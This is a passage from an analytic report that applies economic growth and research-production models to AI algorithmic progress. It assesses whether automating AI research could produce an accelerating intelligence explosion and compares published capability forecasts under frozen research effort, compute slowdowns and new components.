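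$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\varepsilon_{RC}\,\varepsilon_{CA} > 1$$

The first factor is the returns to research, $r$. If AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers, the other two factors multiply to one and the condition becomes $r > 1$.

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee an acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In this model, his conclusion fails if $r$ is below one. An acceleration could also begin while people still do much of the research, if $r$ is high enough.

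### How close the loop is to the threshold

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from benchmark scores. They define $C$ as the exponential of the index, so each extra point multiplies $C$ by the same factor. The relation between scores and training compute gives an $\varepsilon_{CA}$ of about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. They set $r$ to one, so the condition requires research effort to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each point.

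Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain an acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. A gain of about 9 per cent a point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points.

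The comparison depends on several rough assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure also measures the productivity of people, who account for only part of research effort. The table shows how the answer changes under different assumptions. Its second column uses logarithmic rates, so the 9 per cent appears as 8.7.

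| Assumed gain since February 2025 | Research effort per index point | Value of the condition if $r = 1$ | $r$ needed for acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All research is 4x as productive | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| All research is 2x as productive | 4.3% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Labour is 4x as productive and is a third of effort | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| All research is 4x as productive, all gained in the last 8 points | 17% | 1.13 | 0.9 |

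The first row is the published calibration, which falls short of the threshold only because $r$ is set to one. It would cross the threshold with an $r$ of 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite for subfields of AI. The third row is probably more accurate about labour, since one estimate puts staff at around a third of the cost of training models. That row would need an $r$ higher than almost any published figure to cross the threshold.

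The last row matters most for the future. An average over 16 points can hide a return that started near zero and is now above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, on the grounds that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains are still below the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

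A second way to estimate $\varepsilon_{RC}$ gives much lower values. Suppose effective AI labour is $C^{\gamma}K$, where $K$ is the compute used to run AI systems on research. If companies minimise costs, $\varepsilon_{RC}$ equals $\gamma$ times the share of research spending that goes on $K$. Cunningham and colleagues derive a $\gamma$ of 0.15 to 0.3 from older work on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer. If a company spends 5 per cent of its research budget on running AI systems, each index point adds 0.75 to 1.5 per cent to effort. For each point to add 15 per cent, the company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running them.

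The two methods agree only if companies already spend about 30 to 60 per cent of their research budgets on AI labour, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. So either the engineers overstate their gains or $\gamma$ is out of date. The second is plausible because the value of $\gamma$ combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

### If better algorithms need more compute

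The value of 6.5 for $\varepsilon_{CA}$ comes from models trained with different amounts of compute. It applies to algorithmic progress only if a doubling of efficiency is worth as much as a doubling of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't when compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100 and $A$ rises from 10 to 100, capabilities rise tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further rise in $A$ adds nothing until developers have more compute. AI systems doing the research could therefore keep improving the algorithms without becoming more capable themselves.

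Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. There is little historical evidence about how much such a search would find, since leading developers have rarely had to try.

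The condition also assumes that outside inputs are fixed. In practice, more capable systems bring in revenue, which pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues model this as additional loops, which could produce an acceleration even if the loop through algorithms is too weak to do so. These loops would be slower, because companies have to build data centres.

### Research tasks that AI can't do

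The calibration treats research effort as a single quantity, but research consists of many tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025; not the Charles Jones of the 1995 function) models a research budget spread over tasks, a share $s$ of which AI can perform. The tasks are complements, so the slow ones hold back the rest.

In this model, a 1 per cent improvement in AI's productivity speeds up progress by 1 per cent multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on machines. Suppose AI performs half the tasks at the same cost as people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is 0.5. Machines then take half the budget, so a 1 per cent improvement speeds up progress by 0.5 per cent. If AI becomes 100 times as productive, the company shifts its spending towards the human tasks, machines take only 9 per cent of the budget, and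 a further 1 per cent improvement speeds up progress by only 0.09 per cent. Progress is then 3.3 times as fast as at the start.

Even unlimited productivity at the automated tasks has a bounded effect. By Jones's formula, a fixed budget then produces progress

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times as fast as people alone would. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that is 4 times if AI performs half the tasks and 100 times if it performs 90 per cent of them. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the speed-ups are 2 and 10. At high levels of automation, then, the last few tasks matter more than how good AI is at the others.

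### Two components, a spurt and a stall

The same kind of limit can arise among the components of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose training needs two processes, with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, where the compute costs add:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose AI can improve only the second process and both efficiencies start at 1. The table's last column shows the elasticity of $A$ with respect to $A_2$, which equals the second process's share of the compute still needed.

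| $A_2$ | Compute needed | Rise in $A$ since the start | Elasticity of $A$ with respect to $A_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1x | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33x | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.82x | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.98x | 0.01 |

A hundredfold gain in the second process raises overall efficiency by slightly less than a factor of two, and about a third of that increase comes from the first doubling of $A_2$. Further improvement in the second process alone cannot raise the overall gain above a factor of two.

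The feedback loop weakens along with the elasticity. At first, an improvement in $A_2$ noticeably raises $A$, which makes the AI systems better at improving $A_2$ further. As the second process comes to need few resources, each further improvement adds less to $A$ and so less to the ability of the next generation of AI systems.

To see how quickly this can happen, write $\varepsilon$ for the elasticity in the last column and $k$ for the effect of overall efficiency, through capabilities, on the flow of improvements to $A_2$. Overall efficiency accelerates if

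$$(1-\beta) + k\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon) > 1$$

where the term $-(1-\varepsilon)$ accounts for the fall in $\varepsilon$ itself. With $\beta = 0.83$ and $k = 4$, the left-hand side starts at 1.67, well above one. It reaches one when $A_2$ has risen by 73 per cent, at which point $A$ is only 27 per cent higher than at the start. Someone who had measured the loop on the first day and assumed that it would stay that strong would have predicted an explosion.

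After the spurt, overall efficiency grows about as fast as $A_1$. This growth continues if people are still improving the first process, and those who worked on the second can move to the first. If AI systems later learn to improve the first process too, another spurt can follow.

The severity of the bottleneck depends on how the components combine. If overall efficiency were $\sqrt{A_1 A_2}$, the elasticity would stay at 0.5 and a hundredfold gain in $A_2$ would raise $A$ tenfold. Adding is the natural assumption for steps that a computer performs one after another, such as two parts of a training program. Multiplying suits a better optimiser and a better dataset if each raises efficiency by the same factor regardless of the other. AI research has both kinds of component, so two fields with the same $A$ and the same amount of AI labour could accelerate very differently.

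Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where checking takes a lot, as in designing a new architecture. If they are right, the component whose tests use the most compute would tend to be the one that holds back progress.

### Predicting which combinations work

For the recombination view, the most useful account of AI's role predates the current systems. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, start from the number of ideas in the world, $M$. One researcher can learn only part of this total, $M^{\phi}$ with $\phi$ between zero and one, and could combine those ideas in $2^{M^{\phi}}$ ways. The total flow of new ideas is

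$$\dot{M} = b\,L^{\lambda}\;\frac{\left(2^{M^{\phi}}\right)^{q} - 1}{q}$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers and $b$ is a constant. The parameter $q$, between zero and one, describes how well researchers can turn possible combinations into discoveries. Better prediction raises it.

As $q$ approaches zero, the fraction approaches the logarithm of the number of combinations, and the function becomes

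$$\dot{M} = b\ln 2\; L^{\lambda} M^{\phi}$$

This is Charles Jones's 1995 function, with $\phi$ in place of $1-\beta$. Agrawal and his co-authors interpret this case as local search, in which an inventor starts from a combination that works and changes one element at a time, so the number of candidates grows only in proportion to the number of ideas the inventor knows. With a positive $q$, the inventor can search a share of the whole space of possible combinations.

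The difference is large even for a small $q$. The table sets $\phi$ to 0.5 and $bL^{\lambda}$ to one, so it shows the growth rate of ideas with a fixed number of researchers.

| Ideas in the world | Ideas one researcher knows | Growth rate with $q = 0$ | Growth rate with $q = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 6.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.7% | 102% |

With $q = 0$, growth fades. With $q = 0.1$, growth slows until there are about 530 ideas and then speeds up without limit. While growth is still slowing, the second path looks like ordinary diminishing returns, so a forecaster fitting the 1995 function to it would miss the later acceleration.

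Agrawal and colleagues rule this outcome out by assumption. They suppose that $q$ falls towards zero as $M$ grows, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any method of prediction to handle. An advance in AI that raises $q$ or $b$ then speeds up discovery for a time but leaves long-run growth unchanged. Only better access to knowledge, for example from search tools that find relevant papers, raises long-run growth. This growth equals $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ times the growth rate of the number of researchers, so raising $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases long-run growth by a quarter.

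Their assumption needs to be stronger than they state. For the function to approach the 1995 form, $q$ must fall faster than $M^{\phi}$ rises, so that the product $qM^{\phi}$ goes to zero. Suppose $q$ halves each time the number of ideas $M$ is squared. Then $q$ still tends to zero, but when $M$ rises from 10,000 to 100 million, $M^{\phi}$ rises from 100 to 10,000 while $q$ falls only from 0.1 to 0.05. The product rises from 10 to 500, and growth explodes. Nobody has measured $q$ for AI research, so we don't know whether prediction degrades fast enough to prevent this.

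The function also leaves out the cost of testing, which sets the limit in Weitzman's model. A predicted combination usually still needs a training run to confirm it. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 1,000 training runs a year and 1 per cent of its tests succeed. A perfect predictor would raise its finds a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000 a year. After that, experimental compute would be the constraint, because finds could grow only as fast as the number of runs. The jump could be larger if AI found ways to check a method without a full run.

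In an extension of the model, researchers form teams and pool what they know. With $q = 0$, a merged team produces only as much as the two teams did separately. With $q = 0.1$, two researchers who know ten different ideas each would discover 1.5 times as much together as apart. This gain from pooling is a reason to expect AI systems to contribute something that extra human staff wouldn't, since a single model can draw on far more of the literature than one person can read.

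### How far apart the combined ideas are

Companies with access to distant fields won't necessarily draw on them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models how companies choose which ideas to combine when distant combinations bring larger gains but succeed less often. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that AI raises the rate of success at every distance and helps most with distant combinations. In their baseline simulation, automating half of all research tasks multiplies the rate of discovery by 1.6 at a distance of 1 and by 2.7 at a distance of 2.

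This would push firms towards more ambitious research if nothing else changed. But each innovator profits only until a rival's innovation replaces its own, and AI helps the rivals too. A distant combination also opens up new possibilities for others to exploit, so it is likely to be replaced sooner. Firms therefore weigh the larger gain against having less time to profit from it.

In the baseline simulation, firms choose increasingly distant combinations until AI performs about 80 per cent of research tasks, and then move back towards closer ones. Knowledge still grows faster throughout, because discoveries become more frequent, though smaller. In a second simulation, where distant discoveries create more openings for rivals and new firms enter easily, firms start moving back towards closer combinations at about 25 per cent. Knowledge growth there peaks at about 70 per cent automation and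 then declines.

Bazzichi and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts. The reversal also depends on the assumption that distant discoveries create more openings for rivals' follow-on research than close ones do. Without that assumption, more automation would never shorten the distance. But the mechanism could matter for AI developers, whose rivals often match a new model within months. A company might use a large automated workforce to refine its current design because a more radical idea would soon benefit its rivals too.

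Evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows scientific research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent. But a study of AlphaFold2, which predicts the structures of proteins, found that basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to other proteins. AI may narrow research when it works best on topics with plentiful data, but widen it when it supplies missing data, as AlphaFold2 did.

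### What automated researchers have found

METR's expenditure-horizon study used the NanoGPT speedrun to compare AI agents directly with people. The agents tried to speed up training, and METR counted the cost of running them and testing their ideas. When people do the work, each 1 per cent increase in speed costs about \$2,500. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The speedrun's maintainer judged whether the changes were good enough to adopt.

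Cunningham and colleagues compare this levelling off to picking apples, where the agents quickly take the ones within reach. It also fits the recombination model with a small pool and a low success rate, in which researchers run out of useful pairs because they add too few new components. Prime Intellect's agents showed the same weakness, as they depended on human records for new ideas. But the curve in METR's study comes from a single run, so it can't show whether the agents had exhausted the possible combinations or searched badly. Giving them a newly published component after they had levelled off would help to tell the two apart.

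The gains are much larger on tasks with a clear score. Anthropic asks its models to speed up training code, and by its own figures the average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. The early speedrun records also brought large gains, mostly from methods that others had already published, and later gains were much smaller. Speeding up code is largely engineering and can't continue indefinitely on the same chips, and we can't tell from the speed-up alone whether the models invented anything.

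Results are more uneven where the work is harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues cite system cards in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days. They also describe an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. Passing review shows that the work was competent, which is a lower standard than adding a component that others adopt.

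There is some evidence that AI is getting better at prediction, the ability that matters most in the recombination model. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. This comes closer to measuring $q$ than any speed-up of code does. But choosing the next step in a project that people have already framed is a form of local search, so we can infer little from the result about how well a model can search among distant combinations.

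AI systems can also succeed by doing an enormous amount of work. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) uses "grasp" for reaching a result with little work and "grind" for reaching it with a lot of work. His example of grind is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for which the company reported using roughly 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens of output over 88 hours. For Sunehag, recursive self-improvement requires each system to help produce a successor that can make comparable improvements with less work. Progress can speed up without meeting that test if the amount of work grows faster than the difficulty of further improvements. In the knowledge-stock model, that kind of speed-up is a rapid rise in $R$, and it lasts only as long as companies can keep adding compute.

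### Why progress has not doubled in speed

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This seems to conflict with engineers' reports that they work four times as fast and with a 52-fold gain on a research task, but the models above can reconcile these figures. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises effort by a factor of about 1.6. If two equally efficient processes have resource requirements that add, a 52-fold gain in one raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.96. That gain would also occur only once, whereas an acceleration requires gains to keep arriving faster.

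Benjamin Jones's formula gives a similar answer when applied to the share of work that AI systems do. If the 26 per cent that Anthropic reports were a share of research tasks, and AI had unlimited productivity at them, progress would be 1.8 times as fast with $\sigma = 0.5$. The calculation ignores the help that AI gives with the remaining work, and it depends on what counts as a task. AI systems now write over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code, and if that meant 80 per cent of research tasks, progress would be at most 25 times as fast.

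These limits rise steeply as the automated share grows. With $\sigma = 0.5$, raising the share from 26 to 50 per cent lifts the limit from 1.8 times to 4 times, and raising it from 80 to 90 per cent lifts the limit from 25 times to 100 times. The absence of a doubling so far is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI took over most of the remaining tasks.

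## What each model implies for capability forecasts

Forecasts of AI capabilities usually include an equation for algorithmic efficiency, which depends only on the date in some forecasts and on research effort in others. The best-known forecasts don't model which components researchers have or how they combine them, so a forecaster who favours the recombination view has to work out its predictions separately.

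### How existing forecasts represent algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 estimates when AI could change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. It projects spending, hardware and algorithms separately, multiplies them to get effective compute, and finds when the result exceeds the estimated amount needed for such a change. The algorithmic trend starts from progress in computer vision, scaled by a factor from an internal poll because other kinds of model may improve at a different speed. At the centre of the published distributions, efficiency grows about 2.3x a year until it nears an upper limit, and the equation has no term for research effort.

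In the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson developed for Open Philanthropy, efficiency depends on research. The model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each of which combines labour, capital and effective compute. Davidson's fit implies that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though it relies on a spending estimate that he calls shaky.

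Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar equation inside a model of the whole economy:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, $I$ is spending on software research, $\theta$ is a constant and $\phi$ corresponds to $\beta$ in Jones's 1995 function. Because $I$ is total spending, the modeller doesn't have to track researchers and AI labour separately.

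*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extrapolates a measure of capability directly. It starts from METR's 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system completes with an 80 per cent success rate. In the model, the horizon rises with effective compute, which software research increases. Software progress depends on the number of experiments and on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

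The modellers hadn't realised that the project's previous model, like Romer's, assumed that efficiency never gets harder to improve. Correcting this and lowering their estimate of how much early AI systems help with research made the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later. Other changes delayed it by another three.

| Forecast | What makes efficiency grow | What effective compute determines | Median date |
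| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct Approach | The passage of time | Whether a single threshold has been crossed | Transformative AI, 2029 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Human and AI research | Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Automation of all cognitive tasks, 2043 |
| GATE | Research spending | Share of work tasks AI can perform | General AI, 2034 |
| AI Futures Model | Experiments, coding and research taste | Time horizon and research taste | Superhuman coder, December 2031 |

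The dates refer to different milestones and depend on the inputs as well as the equations. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, which also supplies the GATE date, compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. Updating his model for this moves its median earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s, a larger change than would result from many of the disputed changes to the form of the equation.

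None of the four models generates discrete breakthroughs. Open Philanthropy's report assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research and that developers reach full automation within the current approach to machine learning. Davidson then widened the results by eye, partly to allow for discontinuities, which moved the 10th percentile for takeoff length from 0.8 to 0.3 years and the 90th from 12.5 to 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures modellers, raises the possibility of including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope, but the model doesn't include one.

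### Five years with research effort frozen

To compare the models, suppose efficiency has been tripling every year and research effort (staff, experimental compute and AI labour) then stays at its current level for five years.

A fixed time trend ignores the freeze, so efficiency rises by a factor of $3^5 = 243$.

For the stock model, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Jones's 1995 function, in which the growth rate is proportional to $A^{-\beta}$ when effort is constant. If $A$ starts at 1 and initially grows at rate $g$, then

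$$\dot A = g A^{1-\beta} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad A(t) = (1 + \beta g t)^{1/\beta}$$

With $g = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.83$, efficiency rises 7.9-fold in five years.

Kortum's search model gives the same answer. Before the freeze, the total number of recipes tested, $K$, grows about 2.5-fold a year. Afterwards, researchers test the same number of new recipes every year, so after five years $K$ is 5.56 times its value at the freeze. With a Pareto tail of exponent 0.83, efficiency typically rises by a factor of $5.56^{1/0.83}$, or 7.9.

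In the simplest version of Jones's combinatorial model, a constant research effort adds the same number of components every year. With an exponential tail, efficiency is proportional to the number of components, so it rises linearly to $1 + 5 \times 1.10 \approx 6.5$ times its initial value.

| Model | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time trend | 3x | 27x | 243x |
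| Stock of knowledge, $\beta = 0.83$ | 2.2x | 4.9x | 7.9x |
| Kortum, Pareto tail of 0.83 | 2.2x | 4.9x | 7.9x |
| Jones, exponential tail | 2.1x | 4.3x | 6.5x |

The difference between 6.5 and 7.9 comes from the parameters, not from recombination itself, because the simplest version of Jones's model corresponds to a $\beta$ of one. If existing components made new ones slightly easier to evaluate, his model would also give 7.9.

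Uncertainty about the parameters matters more. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) use returns to research of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. With $\lambda = 1$, these values imply gains of 5.4x and 8.6x over the frozen period. Halving both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ in the worked example leaves the returns to research unchanged but raises the gain to 17x, which is still far below 243x.

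### How jumpy the path is

The 7.9x gain from Kortum's search is a geometric mean over possible outcomes. If all progress came from a single search, the best recipe at the start would have an 18 per cent chance ($1/5.56$) of still being the best five years later. The median gain would be 6.2x, with a one in ten chance of 88x or more.

Progress comes from many searches, since people work separately on optimisers, data filters and network designs. Suppose efficiency is the geometric mean of the results of eleven independent searches. Before the freeze, the searches would together produce about ten improvements a year, each raising efficiency by about 12 per cent. Over the five frozen years, the total gain would have an 80 per cent chance of falling between roughly 4x and 16x.

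Jones's 1995 function produces one path, so a forecaster has to add any random variation separately. Search models generate this variation themselves, and its size depends on how many independent lines of research contribute.

### A slowdown in compute

Less growth in compute lowers the slope of the path in both models, though the size of the effect depends on how much research needs experiments. Whitfill and colleagues take the extreme case in which experimental compute is the only input to research. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate $g_C$, and $Y$ is the METR time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, their model gives

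$$\frac{d \ln Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

where $\gamma$ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. The 1 in the brackets stands for larger training runs and $\lambda/\beta$ for better algorithms. Both contributions shrink in proportion when compute slows, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. A fixed time trend would leave the algorithmic part unchanged and understate the delay.

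In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown moves the forecast date for AI systems to reach a time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033. If the systems have to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress takes place after the slowdown.

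The assumption that labour contributes nothing rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. But adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the predicted effect of a slowdown in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent, instead of 50 per cent when labour is left out.

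On the recombination view, the effect of a slowdown depends on how researchers evaluate combinations. If every test needs a training run, as in the version of Kortum's model applied to AI, a slowdown makes improvements rarer but not smaller. When the growth of research effort falls from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, researchers find four or five improvements a year instead of ten, each still worth about 12 per cent. Progress also becomes somewhat less steady. If researchers can predict the results of most combinations without a run, a slowdown reduces progress less. In either case, methods that become more valuable with scale would gain value more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such gains were a large part of past progress.

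### The arrival of a widely useful component

Suppose researchers discover a component that immediately raises efficiency 7.2-fold (Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer), while research effort continues to grow 2.5-fold a year. In the stock model, the higher level of $A$ makes further progress harder, and growth slows to about a fifth of its previous rate. After one year, efficiency is still 3.2 times what it would have been without the discovery, but this ratio falls to 1.8 after two years and 1.3 after three. The discovery brings progress forward by a couple of years and has almost no lasting effect.

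The same happens in Kortum's search model, where a lucky draw sets a record that later recipes are unlikely to beat. In both cases, a period of slow progress follows the jump.

In Weitzman's model, progress can speed up after a discovery. Suppose the field has 100 components and a new one normally combines usefully with one of them, but a particular discovery combines usefully with ten. If each combination gives a 1.2x gain and the gains multiply, follow-up work yields a further 6.2x gain, provided researchers have the compute to test the pairs. Progress slows only when they have tried most of the new pairs.

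This difference distinguishes the models much better than the frozen-effort comparison does. After a breakthrough, a forecaster would expect a lull under the stock model and a burst under the recombination model. The stock model can fit a burst afterwards by raising $k$, the constant that sets research productivity, but it gives no reason to expect one.

### Running out of good combinations

Exhaustion puts a ceiling on the path, and forecasters have built it into their models in quite different ways. In the Direct Approach model, efficiency follows the trend closely until it is near the limit. In Epoch AI's GATE, the growth rate is multiplied by

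$$\frac{\ln S_{\max} - \ln S}{\ln S_{\max} - \ln S_0}$$

where $S_0$ is efficiency at the start and $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling. Growth therefore slows from the first day, and by halfway to the ceiling, in logarithms, this factor has halved it.

Suppose efficiency has a ceiling of 1,000 times today's level and would otherwise triple every year. After five years, the Direct Approach formula gives a gain of 216x and the GATE formula 44x. If research effort is also frozen, the ceiling matters much less, and the GATE formula lowers the stock model's gain only from 7.9x to about 6.5x.

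Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also models returns to research that worsen as software approaches its limits, and the distance to those limits is one of its main parameters. Nobody has measured that distance for AI. The Direct Approach model took its limit from an internal poll, which had a median of about five orders of magnitude.

On the recombination view, each set of components limits how far algorithms can improve, in addition to any physical limit. Progress will stall once researchers have tried every promising combination of known methods, until a useful new component raises the limit. A slowdown would therefore be weaker evidence of a permanent limit than it is in GATE, where the limit is fixed.

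### From efficiency to capability

Forecasters can use an increase in efficiency to calculate how much compute a developer saves, but not to predict what the resulting model can do. They need a second function to predict capabilities, which usually takes effective compute, the product of efficiency and training compute, as its input.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon is a power of effective compute, with an exponent $\gamma$ of about 0.45. They checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in the log time horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after an adjustment for how well each model balanced its size against its data. But the curve flattened somewhat at the high end. If this flattening is real, a compute slowdown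 would delay models' ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

GATE uses a different function, in which AI automates no additional tasks until effective compute passes a threshold, after which the automated share rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. The next table applies three such functions to the frozen-effort example, with training compute also held constant. The first row uses the slope from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, in which tripling effective compute adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last row assumes that AI has just reached the threshold and that full automation needs 10,000 times more effective compute, which is Davidson's best guess for a similar gap.

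| Measure after five years | Time trend (243x) | Stock of knowledge (7.9x) | Jones, exponential tail (6.5x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index | 36 points | 13 points | 12 points |
| Rise in the METR time horizon | 12x | 2.6x | 2.3x |
| Share of remaining tasks automated | 60% | 22% | 20% |

In the table, an efficiency gain counts as an equal gain in training compute, which may overstate what better algorithms can do with a fixed budget.

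Steady growth in efficiency can produce sudden changes in benchmark scores. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes the task 5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Scores on a benchmark made of such tasks would stay near zero for years, rise steeply and then flatten near the maximum, even if efficiency grew steadily. A sudden rise in scores is therefore weak evidence of a sudden advance in algorithms.

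The choice of function relating time horizon to effective compute can move a forecast by years. The AI Futures modellers prefer a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially in effective compute. They argue that an AI system able to outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential. With Kokotajlo's parameters, switching to an ordinary exponential moves the forecast for full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034, even though the assumptions about algorithmic progress stay the same.

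### The acceleration since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it is less sensitive to the saturation of any one of them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than the earlier rate of 8. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score was 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, in September 2026. The best score has therefore kept rising at close to the faster rate, rather than jumping once.

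If each tripling of effective compute adds seven points, the extra seven points a year mean that effective compute is multiplied each year by about three times as much as before. From April 2024 to September 2026, this compounds to about 14 times as much effective compute as the earlier trend would have produced.

The earlier period may instead have been the unusual one. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the index should rise by about 16 points a year, which is close to the later rate and twice the earlier one. This agreement is weak evidence, because researchers derived the slope from the same index and the calculation would also have given 16 points a year before 2024.

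Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the obvious candidate for a new component. OpenAI previewed the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. That was five months after the estimated change of slope, but such estimates are too imprecise for the gap to mean much. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning already existed, so o1 is easy to describe as a recombination, at least in hindsight.

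A component with a fixed gain doesn't explain the later data. Even a 14-fold gain would have raised the index only once, by 17 points, and growth should then have returned to its old rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by 17 points, compared with about 9 at the old rate. Either the gain from reasoning grew after 2024 or other improvements followed it.

Growth in research effort alone is a poor explanation for the acceleration in efficiency growth from threefold to ninefold a year. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.83$, effort would have had to double at once and then grow 6.2-fold a year, for a total rise of about 160-fold between April 2024 and September 2026. The number of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, or about 18-fold over the same period, and staff grew more slowly. AI labour may have added to research effort recently, but by early 2025, when the acceleration was already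 under way, studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers.

More compute better explains the faster trend, provided it includes compute outside pre-training. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, Kokotajlo attributes the trend mainly to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from 2024. He notes that other benchmarks sped up along with the time horizon, which is evidence against the change being the start of the faster-than-exponential growth his own model predicts.

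Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI estimates that multiplying this inference compute by 10 to 100 improves capability about as much as multiplying training compute by 10, within limits. At that rate, a 14-fold gain would take between 14 and about 190 times more inference compute per task. The upper figure is beyond what most single techniques can achieve, so inference could plausibly account for some or much of the acceleration. That part would not be a gain in training efficiency, although it needed a new method that could use the extra compute.

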